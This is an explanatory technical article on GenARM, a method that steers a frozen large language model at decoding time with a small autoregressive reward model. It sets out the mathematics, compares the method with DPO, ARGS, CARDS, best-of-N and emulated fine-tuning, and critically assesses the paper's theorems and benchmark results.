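# GenARM: guiding a large frozen language model with a small autoregressive reward model

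## What GenARM is and the problem it addresses

GenARM is a method for steering a large language model towards answers that people prefer while keeping the model's weights frozen. A second model, often a much smaller one, runs alongside it. This second model is trained on human comparisons between answers, and at each step of generation it scores every possible next piece of text. GenARM combines those scores with the large model's probabilities and draws the next piece from the combination.

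Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024) posted *GenARM* in October 2024, and it appeared in 2025 at ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences. The name is short for "reward guided generation with autoregressive reward model". Yuancheng Xu of the University of Maryland did the work as part of an internship at JPMorgan Chase, with six coauthors at Maryland, JPMorgan AI Research and Capital One.

GenARM is a test-time alignment method, meaning that it steers a model's output towards human preferences during generation, without retraining the model. More specifically, it is a form of guided decoding that chooses each next token by combining the frozen model's probabilities with a reward signal. Several such methods preceded GenARM, and most of them aim, more or less exactly, at a target that comes from the standard way of training models on preferences. The difficulty is reaching that target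 without that training.

### From human comparisons to a reward

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens so far, $y_{<t}$, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one, appends it and runs the model again. The probability of a complete response $y$ is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

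$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_t \pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

Developers usually take a model trained on a large body of raw text and fine-tune it on examples of good responses. The result is called an SFT model (for supervised fine-tuning), and it has not yet been trained on which of two answers people prefer. Guided decoding methods steer a frozen model, called the base model, which is typically an SFT model.

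People often find it easier to judge between two answers than to write a good one. So a labeller reads a prompt with two responses and marks the better, which yields a preference pair: a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. To get from many such pairs to a numerical reward $r(x,y)$, researchers mostly rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of comparisons from 1952. It assumes that

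$$P(y_w \succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal rewards mean an even chance. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Training a reward model means adjusting $r$ until the labellers' actual choices become as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing the loss

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

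In practice $r$ is itself a language model, usually a copy of the SFT model with an extra layer on top that outputs a single number. It is called a trajectory-level reward model because that number scores a whole finished response. The loss contains only differences between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt doesn't change the loss.

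### The target distribution

With a reward model in hand, the obvious step would be to make the language model produce whatever scores highest. That tends to go wrong. The reward model is accurate only on text that resembles its training data, and a language model that chases the score alone can drift away from such text, or collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers. The standard objective, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues set it out in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), therefore subtracts a penalty:

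$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r(x,y)]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\big).$$

The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the base model's. It is zero when the two agree and grows as the new model favours responses that were improbable under the base model. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence.

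This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

The base probability of each complete response is multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$, and the product is divided by $Z(x)$, the sum of these products over all possible responses, so that the new probabilities add up to 1. A smaller $\beta$ gives the reward more influence. Suppose only two responses exist, a dull one with base probability 0.8 and reward 0, and a better one with base probability 0.2 and reward 1. The better response's probability rises to about 0.40 at $\beta=1$ and about 0.65 at $\beta=0.5$.

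Developers normally approach this distribution by training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm updates the weights to raise the score minus the penalty. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues solved the formula above for $r$ and noticed that $Z(x)$, which nobody can compute, cancels out of the difference in the Bradley-Terry loss. What remains is a loss on the language model $\pi_\theta$ alone. Let $s_\theta(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)$ stand for how far training has raised the log probability of a response above its value under the base model. The loss is then

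$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[s_\theta(y_w)-s_\theta(y_l)\big]\Big)\Big],$$

and minimizing it fine-tunes the model directly on the preference pairs.

Either way, someone has to update the model's weights, and few groups can afford to do that for a model with tens of billions of parameters. The expense also recurs, because weights trained for one blend of helpfulness and caution are of limited use to someone who wants a different blend, and each new base model needs its own training run. Outsiders can't update the weights of some models at all because, as Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues observe in *Transfer Q* (2024), the owners give them access to little more than the logits, the raw scores behind the next-token probabilities.

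### Why a decoder cannot simply apply the formula

In principle, the closed form makes retraining unnecessary because it needs only the base model's probabilities and the reward. But it assigns weights to complete responses, and a generator has to choose each token before the response is complete.

One can work out what the correct next-token rule would be. Summing the closed form over every way the response could continue gives

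$$\pi^*(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{base}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\;\mathbb{E}_{y_{>t}\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\!\Big[\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)\Big].$$

The formula multiplies the base model's probability for a token by the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over all the ways the base model might finish the response after that token. The number of possible endings grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 100 tokens still to come, it exceeds $10^{450}$, so exact computation is infeasible. Even a rough estimate by sampling would take many completions for each candidate token at each step.

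A reward model trained only on full responses may give arbitrary scores to the unfinished text that a decoder needs to evaluate. *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves this for reward models trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. The score of any stretch of text can be written as the sum of its tokens' rewards. Training constrains only the totals for complete responses, which leaves far more unknowns than equations, so the scores of partial responses can take any values and still fit. In the extreme case, every partial response scores zero and the whole reward comes from the last token. A decoder guided by such a reward model would write exactly what the unguided base model would write, up to the final token.

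The theorem covers only what the training loss determines, so real reward models may still score partial answers reasonably well. For example, a network that has learned to penalize insults in whole answers might also penalize them in half answers. Rashid and colleagues ran a small check using 40 pairs of human-written summaries of Reddit posts. They left a quarter of the pairs whole and cut the rest to 25%, 50% or 75% of their length, and two people picked the more promising text in each pair. With ties removed, a full-response reward model agreed with them 80% of the time on whole summaries, but only 50%, 43% and 50% of the time on the three cut lengths, which is no better than chance. With only about ten pairs at each length, the exact figures mean little, but the drop is in the direction the theorem suggests.

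Their remedy was to train the reward model on truncated pairs, assuming that the opening of a preferred response is also preferable to the opening of the rejected one. This gives partial scores a definite meaning, but the resulting decoder follows a ratio of the RLHF solutions for two adjacent lengths, so it does not reproduce the single target distribution above.

### Earlier workarounds

ARGS (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) guides a base model by scoring partial texts with a reward model. At each step it takes the $k$ tokens that the base model finds most likely and appends each one to the text so far. It then adds the reward model's score for each resulting text, multiplied by a weight $w$, to the base model's score for the token. It picks the token with the highest sum or samples among the candidates. This requires $k$ reward model evaluations per token, with $k=10$ in the main experiments.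 Average reward was 19.56% higher than with ordinary greedy decoding, although the same reward model both steered and graded the texts. As $w$ increased, the average reward of the finished texts rose and then fell. Khanov and colleagues suspect that a large weight favours short-term reward. The fall is also what one would expect if a partial text's score predicts the final score poorly.

Transfer-Q, the method of Chakraborty and colleagues, uses the reward model to score complete responses. For each of ten candidate tokens, an already aligned model, typically trained with DPO, generates the rest of the response. The reward model scores the result, and the decoder favours candidates whose completions scored well. The completions come from an aligned model because a token's value depends on how a good response would continue after it, and completions from the unaligned base model understate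 that value. Without shortcuts, a 128-token answer requires 1,280 completions. The implementation that Xu and colleagues tested cuts each completion off after 20 tokens, which saves time but brings back the problem of scoring partial text. The method also requires an existing aligned model, though not necessarily one trained for the same reward.

Li, Wang and colleagues described CARDS, which generates a response in short segments, in *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (2024). A language model's uncertainty about the next token is usually low in the middle of a phrase and high at the start of a new one, so CARDS ends a segment when that uncertainty crosses a threshold. The reward model then scores the text up to that point, and CARDS either keeps the segment or discards it and samples another, which wastes the computation spent on the discarded segment. The method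 also assumes that reward models stay accurate on partial text as long as it stops at a natural boundary. Li and colleagues support this with measurements on a 7B model (7 billion parameters), where scores for such segments closely tracked the scores of full responses. But *TreeBoN* (2024), a paper on a rival search method, reports that for responses longer than 128 tokens, the score with a third of the response written had little correlation with the final score, even at natural boundaries. The assumption may well hold for short answers and fail for long ones.

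In best-of-N, the base model writes $N$ full responses, the reward model scores each, and the user gets the best. The reward model never has to score partial text, so it is used exactly as it was trained. In the dialogue tests of Rashid and colleagues, best-of-10 earned a higher average reward than every token-by-token method. But the base model must generate $N$ complete responses, which takes a lot of compute when the model is large. Additional samples also bring diminishing returns. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024) that the KL divergence from the base model is at most $\log N-(N-1)/N$, about 1.8 for $N=16$. Since this limit grows only with the logarithm of $N$, moving far from the base model takes exponentially many samples.

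*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) quantifies the trade-off for a randomized version of best-of-N and simplified text whose symbols are independent. Selecting among whole blocks takes exponentially more samples than selecting symbol by symbol, but the latter requires a reward evaluation at every step. Token-level guidance is therefore more efficient if each evaluation takes little compute and the score for unfinished text can be trusted. To meet these conditions, GenARM trains a reward model that computes a response's score from one score per token, so a single pass rates every candidate for the next token.

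## The autoregressive reward model and the decoding rule

To score every candidate token in a single pass, Xu and colleagues use a language model, $\pi_r$, as the reward model. The reward of a response is the log probability that $\pi_r$ gives it:

$$r(x,y)=\log\pi_r(y\mid x)=\sum_t \log \pi_r(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

*GenARM* calls this an autoregressive reward model because each token's score depends on the tokens before it. *UniARM* (2026), a later method for serving several preferences at once, starts from the same definition.

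Training uses the same preference pairs and the same Bradley-Terry loss as a trajectory-level reward model, with the sum in place of the single score:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta_r\sum_t\log\pi_r(y_{w,t}\mid x,y_{w,<t})-\beta_r\sum_t\log\pi_r(y_{l,t}\mid x,y_{l,<t})\Big)\Big].$$

The constant $\beta_r$ scales the rewards. Suppose the preferred response has a total log probability of −40 and the rejected one −60. With $\beta_r=0.05$, the scaled margin is $0.05\times 20=1$ and the loss is $-\log\sigma(1)\approx 0.31$. The loss would be 0.69 if the totals were equal and 1.31 if they were swapped.

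Training requires no labels for individual tokens. The loss raises the total score of preferred responses relative to rejected ones, and the network learns how to distribute that change across the tokens. Xu and colleagues trained a model on harmlessness comparisons and show its token scores for two answers to a question about dealing with people who disagree. "Respect" and "kind" score high in the harmless answer, while "ignore" and "cruel" score low in the harmful one. This example illustrates the idea but doesn't test it, since it uses only one prompt. Training the autoregressive reward model took 12,162 seconds, compared with 11,722 for a trajectory-level reward model built on the same 7B model.

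### How the loss differs from DPO's

DPO's loss measures each response's log probability relative to its log probability under a reference model, normally the base model. GenARM's loss compares the two responses' log probabilities directly, without a reference model. It equals DPO's loss when the reference model gives both responses the same probability.

A DPO model's probabilities reflect both the preferences and the reference model's probabilities, so only the ratio between the two models represents the reward. In GenARM, $\log\pi_r$ represents the whole reward, and the loss doesn't include a base model. GenARM uses the base model only during generation, so the same reward model can guide both a 7B model and a 70B model.

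Dropping the reference model biases the initial reward against longer responses. A DPO model begins as a copy of its reference, so every margin starts at zero. An autoregressive reward model begins as a copy of an SFT model, so its first rewards are that model's log probabilities, which are lower for longer responses. If tokens average a log probability of −1 and $\beta_r=0.05$, a preferred response of 200 tokens and a rejected one of 100 start with a scaled margin of −5 and a loss of about 5. Training has to overcome this length penalty before the reward can reflect what people prefer.

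### The decoding rule

With this reward, the closed-form target for complete responses becomes the base model's probability times $\pi_r(y\mid x)^{1/\beta}$, divided by a constant. Both factors are products over tokens, so GenARM applies the same multiplication one token at a time:

$$\tilde\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{base}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\;\pi_r(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})^{1/\beta}.$$

The software computes this product for every token in the vocabulary, divides by the sum and draws a token. With a vocabulary of three tokens, the calculation might look like this:

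| Token | Base model | Reward model | Result at β = 1 | Result at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.14 |

At $\beta=1$ the products are 0.05, 0.18 and 0.06, and dividing them by their sum, 0.29, gives the fourth column. Setting $\beta=0.5$ squares the reward model's probabilities first, which strengthens the guidance.

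The strength of the guidance depends on the product of $\beta$ and $\beta_r$. If training succeeds perfectly, $\beta_r\log\pi_r$ equals the Bradley-Terry reward up to a constant, so the target distribution is the one for that reward with a KL penalty of $\beta\beta_r$. In their first experiment, Xu and colleagues use $\beta=1$ and $\beta_r=0.05$, which gives a penalty of 0.05. This is weaker than the penalty of 0.1 they use to train the DPO model in the same experiment, so $\beta=1$ allows the reward to have a strong influence.

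Multiplying two language models' probabilities can also make the output less random, regardless of the preferences $\pi_r$ has learned. If $\pi_r$ were identical to the base model, the rule at $\beta=1$ would square each probability and renormalize, which is the same as sampling from the base model at a temperature of 0.5. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would become 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. With unlimited data, training would remove all influence of the SFT model from which $\pi_r$ started. After one or three epochs of fine-tuning, some of that influence probably remains, so part of GenARM's effect may come from this reduction in randomness.

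The rule only works if both models split text into the same tokens, since it multiplies their probabilities token by token. Xu and colleagues use models from one family in each experiment. The rule also needs the base model's probability for every token in the vocabulary. Anyone running an open-weight model has these, but a service that returns only text, or only the few most likely tokens, doesn't provide them. Each new token takes one forward pass through each model, so a 7B reward model roughly doubles the computation for a 7B base model and adds about a tenth for a 70B one.

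### Two related designs

Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, had already steered a large model with small ones. Their method, emulated fine-tuning, multiplies the large model's probability for each token by a ratio:

$$\pi_{\text{large}}(y_t)\times\frac{\pi_{\text{small, tuned}}(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{small, untuned}}(y_t)}.$$

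This adds the difference between the small tuned and untuned models' log probabilities to those of the large model. For example, it can add the difference between the 7B Llama-2 chat and base models to the 70B base model. The ratio of the two small models' probabilities isolates what fine-tuning changed. If fine-tuning changed nothing, the ratio is 1 everywhere, and the large model's output is not sharpened or otherwise changed.

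Emulated fine-tuning needs two small-model passes per token where GenARM needs one, a difference that matters less as the base model gets larger. But it works with any tuned and untuned pair already released. It also weakens the contrast that Xu and colleagues draw with DPO, which they describe as tied to one base model. One could train a small model with DPO, take the ratio of its probabilities to those of the SFT model it started from, and apply that ratio to a larger model.

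Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, also score the whole vocabulary in one pass, but their scores are not log probabilities. The score of a token estimates the reward of the best complete response that begins with the text so far plus that token. Training alternates between the Bradley-Terry loss on complete responses and a second loss,

$$\tfrac12\Big[V(y_{\le t}\mid x)-\max_{y_{t+1}}V(y_{\le t+1}\mid x)\Big]^2,$$

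which pulls the value $V$ of each partial response towards that of its best one-token extension. Repeated along the response, this carries the final score back to the beginning. Generating 100 summaries took 5 minutes, against about 30 for methods that run the reward model separately on each candidate token.

This value function scores a partial response by its highest-reward ending, even if the base model would almost never write that ending. The exact next-token rule averages $\exp(r/\beta)$ over endings sampled from the base model. The highest reward dominates that average only when $\beta$ is very small, so the two agree only under very strong guidance.

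### What the expressiveness theorem proves

A trajectory-level reward model can output any numbers. The rewards of an autoregressive reward model have to be log probabilities, so their exponentials must sum to 1 over all responses to a prompt. One might worry that this rules out some preferences. Xu and colleagues prove that it doesn't. Take any reward function $r$ and define

$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp r(x,y)}{\sum_z \exp r(x,z)},\qquad\text{so that}\qquad \log\pi_r(y\mid x)=r(x,y)-\log\sum_z\exp r(x,z).$$

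The sum is over all possible responses $z$ and is finite if responses have a maximum length. Since $\pi_r$ is a probability distribution over responses, it factors into next-token probabilities, as GenARM requires. The subtracted term depends only on the prompt, so it changes neither the Bradley-Terry loss nor the target distribution. So every reward function has an equivalent in GenARM's form.

This equivalent reward is also unique. If two such rewards differ only by a function of the prompt, $\log\pi_1=\log\pi_2+f(x)$, then exponentiating and summing over all responses gives $1=e^{f(x)}$, so $f(x)=0$.

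Uniqueness bears on the 2024 theorem of Rashid and colleagues, under which an ordinary reward model may score partial responses arbitrarily. In GenARM's form, the rewards of all complete responses determine the score of every token:

$$\log\pi_r(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})=\log\!\!\sum_{\text{endings of }y_{\le t}}\!\!e^{r(x,y)}\;-\;\log\!\!\sum_{\text{endings of }y_{<t}}\!\!e^{r(x,y)}.$$

A token scores well if the endings still possible after it hold a large share of the total.

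However, this requires the rewards of all possible responses, and a preference dataset contains very few of those responses. Training can lower a rejected response's total score by 20 by subtracting 20 from one token's score or 1 from each of 20 tokens' scores, and the loss on that pair is the same either way. With real data, the token scores therefore still depend heavily on how the network generalizes.

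### The gap between tokens and complete responses

The theorem is about distributions over complete responses, but GenARM's sampler renormalizes at every token, which generally produces a different distribution. For example, with $\beta=1$ and two-token responses, the first token could be *a* or *b*, with both models giving each a probability of 0.5. The second token is *c* or *d*. After *a*, the base model gives *c* a probability of 0.9 and *d* 0.1, and the reward model has these reversed. After *b*, both models give *c* and *d* 0.5 each.

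| Response | Base model | Reward model | Product | Exact target | Token rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ac* | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.0225 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| *ad* | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.0225 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| *bc* | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| *bd* | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.37 | 0.25 |

Responses start with *a* 26% of the time under the exact target and 50% of the time under the token rule. Every response that starts with *a* is improbable under one of the two models, and the exact target's first-token probabilities reflect this. The token rule chooses the first token using only the models' first-token probabilities, which are all 0.5. At the second token, the products sum to 0.18 after *a* and 0.5 after *b*. The token rule divides by these sums, which removes the evidence that *a* was a poor choice.

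The two distributions coincide when the product of these sums along a response is the same for every response. Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026) make this point in *PoEM* about a similar decoder that multiplies models trained on different rewards, writing that the token-level version is "not generally identical" to the distribution over complete responses. Mitchell and colleagues likewise called their token rule a "per-timestep approximation". Xu and colleagues cite that work as a source for their sampling rule but present the rule without this caveat.

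GenARM claims that its method can steer a base model towards any distribution that an ordinary reward model can reach. This holds only in a weaker form. For any target $\pi^*$ that gives probability only to text the base model can generate, the token rule reproduces $\pi^*$ exactly if $\pi_r$ is proportional to $(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{base}})^\beta$ at each token. But this $\pi_r$ depends on the base model, which does not appear in GenARM's training loss.

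It is less clear how much the gap matters in practice. Hamidieh and colleagues use the token-level rule to predict what reinforcement learning on a combination of rewards would produce. Their predictions recover most of the gain in reward, often with errors no larger than the difference between two training runs, which suggests that the approximation can work well. But their models all start from the same reference model, and training usually penalizes them for moving away from it, so they seldom diverge as sharply as the two models in the example. GenARM's reward model neither starts from the base model nor is penalized for moving away from it, so its gap could be larger.

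*Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) describes an algorithm that reduces the gap. It writes many responses in parallel and gives each a weight. After each token, it multiplies the weight by the token's unnormalized product divided by the probability of drawing that token. It then resamples, copying responses with high weights and dropping those with low ones. If the algorithm draws tokens using the token rule, this ratio is the sum by which the rule divides. In the example, the weights of responses starting with *a* are multiplied by 0.18 at the second token and those of responses starting with *b* by 0.5, which lowers the share of *a* from 50% to the correct 26%. The result approaches the exact target as the number of parallel responses grows, but both models have to process all of them.

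### The token score as an advantage

Xu and colleagues also interpret the token scores as taking the future into account. In reinforcement learning, the advantage of an action is how much better it is than the policy's usual choice in the same situation, counting all later consequences. A theorem by Joey Hejna and colleagues implies that if $\pi_r$ minimizes GenARM's loss, it gives each token's advantage for a policy that maximizes reward while keeping its choices varied.

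The theorem depends on an assumption about how people compare responses. The Bradley-Terry model, as RLHF uses it, assumes that they compare total rewards. Hejna's result assumes that they compare regret, which is how far each step fell short of the best available choice. Someone who checks a proof line by line might judge by regret, but a labeller who reads two finished answers may pick the one that turned out better. Xu and colleagues do not test which assumption fits their data.

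Even if the assumption holds, the advantage is calculated for the wrong continuation, one in which $\pi_r$ writes the rest of the response by itself. In the two-token example, the reward model scores *a* and *b* equally because *d* would usually follow *a* if the reward model were writing alone, but the base model usually writes *c* after *a*.

### Whether training finds good token scores

Even if a suitable $\pi_r$ exists, training may not find it. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of reward model built from the same six language models, which had 1 to 8 billion parameters. One was an ordinary trajectory-level model, with a linear layer on top. The other took its reward from log probabilities, measured relative to a reference model as in DPO. Both were trained with the same loss on the same 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback,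 a public preference dataset. The table gives the share of test pairs that each kind ranked correctly, averaged over the six models and three runs.

| Test pairs | Linear layer | Log probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, new pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| The same, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| The same, in French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| The same, in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| Mathematics (RewardBench) | 51.3% | 73.7% |
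| Mathematics (RewardMATH) | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| Code (RewardBench) | 75.4% | 83.0% |

The log-probability rewards did worse on new pairs from the training dataset and on reworded or translated versions of those pairs, but they did as well or better in the unfamiliar domains of mathematics and code.

Razin and colleagues attribute the weakness to reliance on surface wording. Raising the probability of one token takes probability away from the alternatives, including synonyms, so training on "sure" can lower the score of "certainly". A linear layer works on internal representations, which tend to be similar for responses with similar meanings. In a smaller experiment, they trained both kinds of model to prefer four phrases of agreement over four of disagreement. Both learned to rank these phrases perfectly, but on paraphrases the linear-layer models were always right, while the log-probability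 models were right only about 2% of the time, far below chance.

Razin and colleagues also tested a reward without a reference model, like GenARM's, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the largest of their six models, and found the same pattern. That pattern is a concern for GenARM because a base model may phrase things differently from the responses in the preference data.

These tests measure how well a model ranks finished responses, not how well it guides generation. In another of their experiments, they trained a 1B model to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Its log-probability reward picked the valid route in 99.3% of new pairs, but the model never generated a valid route. Multiplying the original model's probabilities by the learned ratio would exactly reproduce the trained model, so a decoder guided that way would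 also fail.

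## Results against DPO and other decoding methods, from 7B to 70B models

Xu and colleagues tested GenARM by comparing its text with the output of DPO models and earlier decoding methods. They first used a reward model the same size as the base model, then used a 7B reward model to guide base models of up to 70B.

### Models of equal size

The first comparison reuses the ARGS paper's set-up. The base model is LLaMA-7B-SFT, which the ARGS team fine-tuned on the preferred responses in HH-RLHF, a dataset in which people chose the more helpful and harmless of two chatbot replies. Xu and colleagues trained GenARM's reward model and a DPO model from this base model for one epoch each, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The other decoding methods used the trajectory-level reward model released with ARGS.

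Each method answered 300 test prompts, with at most 128 tokens per answer. GPT-4 read the answers in pairs and scored each from 1 to 10, with the higher score winning. The last column counts a tie as half a win.

| Comparison | Win | Tie | Loss | Win + ½ tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenARM against DPO | 48.0% | 6.9% | 45.1% | 51.4% |
| GenARM against ARGS | 65.3% | 8.2% | 26.4% | 69.4% |
| GenARM against Transfer-Q | 66.2% | 5.9% | 27.9% | 69.2% |
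| GenARM against CARDS | 54.7% | 5.2% | 40.1% | 57.3% |
| ARGS against DPO | 24.4% | 4.9% | 70.7% | 26.9% |
| Transfer-Q against DPO | 31.0% | 5.4% | 63.6% | 33.7% |
| CARDS against DPO | 37.9% | 8.1% | 54.0% | 41.9% |

With 300 prompts, the standard error of the last column is just under 3 percentage points. GenARM's 51.4% against DPO is only half a standard error above an even split. Xu and colleagues say both that GenARM matches DPO and that it slightly outperforms DPO, but the data support only the first claim. The lead over CARDS is about two and a half standard errors, and the leads over ARGS and Transfer-Q are much too large to be due to chance.

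The paper's error margins are far smaller, at 0.6 points or less. The win, tie and loss rates are all multiples of a ninth of a point, which is what grading the same 300 pairs three times would produce. The margins therefore probably reflect how consistently GPT-4 graded and don't include the variation that comes from the choice of prompts.

The comparison leaves out the unguided base model, so it doesn't measure how much the guidance improved the answers. It also includes only one DPO model, trained with a stronger KL penalty than GenARM's settings imply, and a weaker penalty might have raised or lowered its score. The grading criteria include detail and depth, which tend to favour longer answers, and the scores aren't corrected for length. The 128-token limit only partly reduces that effect.

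*LLMdoctor* (Shen, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reports the same seven comparisons with GPT-4o as the judge, and gives GenARM 52.3% against DPO. These figures add little as an independent check because they are surprisingly close to the originals. GenARM's loss rates against DPO, ARGS, Transfer-Q and CARDS are 45.11%, 26.45%, 27.79% and 39.71%, where Xu and colleagues had 45.11%, 26.44%, 27.89% and 40.11%. A new judge and newly generated answers would normally move such rates by a few points, and Shen and colleagues also list a limit of 512 tokens instead of 128.

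Shen and colleagues' own method, LLMdoctor, scored 62.1% against GenARM. GenARM's training loss can assign part of the reward to neutral words such as "and", which LLMdoctor is designed to prevent. It compares the probabilities the base model gives each token when instructed to be helpful and when instructed to be lazy. Tokens whose probability changes a lot get a positive reward in preferred responses and a negative one in rejected responses, and the rest get none. A small model trained on these rewards then guides the base model by multiplying probabilities, much as in GenARM. The lead is well outside sampling error, but its size depends on how well Shen and colleagues ran GenARM.

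### Generation time

Xu and colleagues timed the generation of 128 tokens on one NVIDIA RTX A6000 graphics card, with a 7B base model and a 7B reward model. GenARM took 7.28 seconds, ARGS 7.74, CARDS 87.09 and Transfer-Q 130.53. These times don't include one for the unguided base model, the comparison a prospective user would most want.

*Test-Time Alignment for Large Language Models via Textual Model Predictive Control* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares GenARM's speed with that of unguided generation. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a long chat response took 8 seconds without guidance and 16 seconds with GenARM. However, they ran GenARM on a faster card, an H200, because its memory use would have restricted the batch size on the card they used for everything else. On equal hardware, GenARM would probably more than double the response time. ARGS took 363 seconds per response in the same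 test, and the faster card alone is unlikely to explain that gap. ARGS may therefore come close to GenARM's speed only on short answers.

### A 7B reward model guiding larger models

The second experiment uses Tulu2, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. At each size, the institute released an SFT model and a DPO model trained from it on UltraFeedback, so the DPO baseline doesn't depend on Xu and colleagues' tuning. Xu and colleagues trained an autoregressive reward model and a trajectory-level reward model on the same dataset, both starting from the 7B SFT model, and used them to guide the SFT models of all three sizes.

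The test was AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 instructions on which GPT-4 compares each answer with that of a reference model. It yields a raw win rate and a length-controlled one. The second comes from a statistical model of the judge's choices that includes the difference in length between the two answers, and it estimates the win rate if that difference were zero. To compare guidance with full training, Xu and colleagues report the share of the gap recovered:

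$$\text{gap recovered}=\frac{w_{\text{guided}}-w_{\text{SFT}}}{w_{\text{DPO}}-w_{\text{SFT}}},$$

where $w$ is a win rate against the same reference. If the SFT model won 60% of the time, the DPO model 80% and the guided model 75%, guidance would have recovered 75% of the gap.

The results depend somewhat on the reference model:

| Base model | Reference: Tulu2-7B | Reference: GPT-4 | GenARM directly against DPO |
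|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | GenARM ahead of DPO | About equal | GenARM ahead |
| 13B | GenARM just behind DPO | About equal | GenARM ahead |
| 70B | Over 70% of the gap recovered | Over 60% recovered (length-controlled), 50% (raw) | DPO slightly ahead |

GenARM improved on the SFT model at every size, and it came close to DPO at 70B without training a 70B model. Its lead at 7B is harder to interpret because GenARM uses about twice as much computation per token as DPO at that size, and its less random output could account for part of the lead.

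Xu and colleagues used quantized 70B models, which store the weights at lower precision to save memory, because they lacked the computing power for full precision. They quantized both the SFT and DPO models, so the comparison is even, although full precision might change the size of the gap.

ARGS did worse than GenARM at every size. It produced gibberish with its usual reward weight of 1.5, so Xu and colleagues lowered the weight to 0.4, the largest value they found that avoided this. They suspect that the trajectory-level reward model misjudges partial text more as answers grow longer. This explanation fits the theory, but the need to retune is weak evidence for it, because a new reward model with a different range of scores would also need a new weight.

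Best-of-16 was a stronger baseline. GenARM beat it at every model size when Tulu2-7B was the reference. When GPT-4 was the reference, GenARM still had the higher raw win rate, but best-of-16 had the higher length-controlled win rate and also passed the 70B DPO model on that measure. Xu and colleagues attribute this reversal to best-of-16's answers being much shorter than GPT-4's, which the length correction favors. In direct comparisons with GenARM, best-of-16 won less than half the time at every size on both measures.

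The direct comparison is the most relevant to which method is better, and it favours GenARM even when corrected for length. GPT-4 overrates long answers when used as a judge, so length may explain part of GenARM's raw win rates. The difference in computation is clearer, since the 70B model has to write 16 responses for best-of-16 and only one for GenARM.

The experiment omits an obvious baseline, emulated fine-tuning, which would have needed only the 7B SFT model and its DPO version, both already in use. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer et al., 2026) classes GenARM as a form of emulated fine-tuning that differs mainly in how it estimates the token reward. In that paper's tests, emulated fine-tuning earned a higher average reward than greedy decoding from a DPO model for all four models on all six preference datasets. Without this baseline, we can't tell from the Tulu2 results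 whether training a dedicated reward model gains anything over taking the ratio of two released models.

### What "weak-to-strong" means here

Xu and colleagues call their result an example of weak-to-strong generalization, a term from a 2023 paper by Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI. Burns's team studied how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. As a stand-in, they trained a strong model on a weaker model's labels, including its mistakes, and measured how far the strong model outperformed the weaker one.

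In GenARM's experiment, Tulu2-70B stays frozen while a 7B reward model guides it. The 7B model learns its judgments from UltraFeedback, whose ratings come from GPT-4, a more capable model than Tulu2-70B. GPT-4 is also the judge in AlpacaEval 2, so the test largely measures how far a 7B model can steer a 70B one toward GPT-4's preferences.

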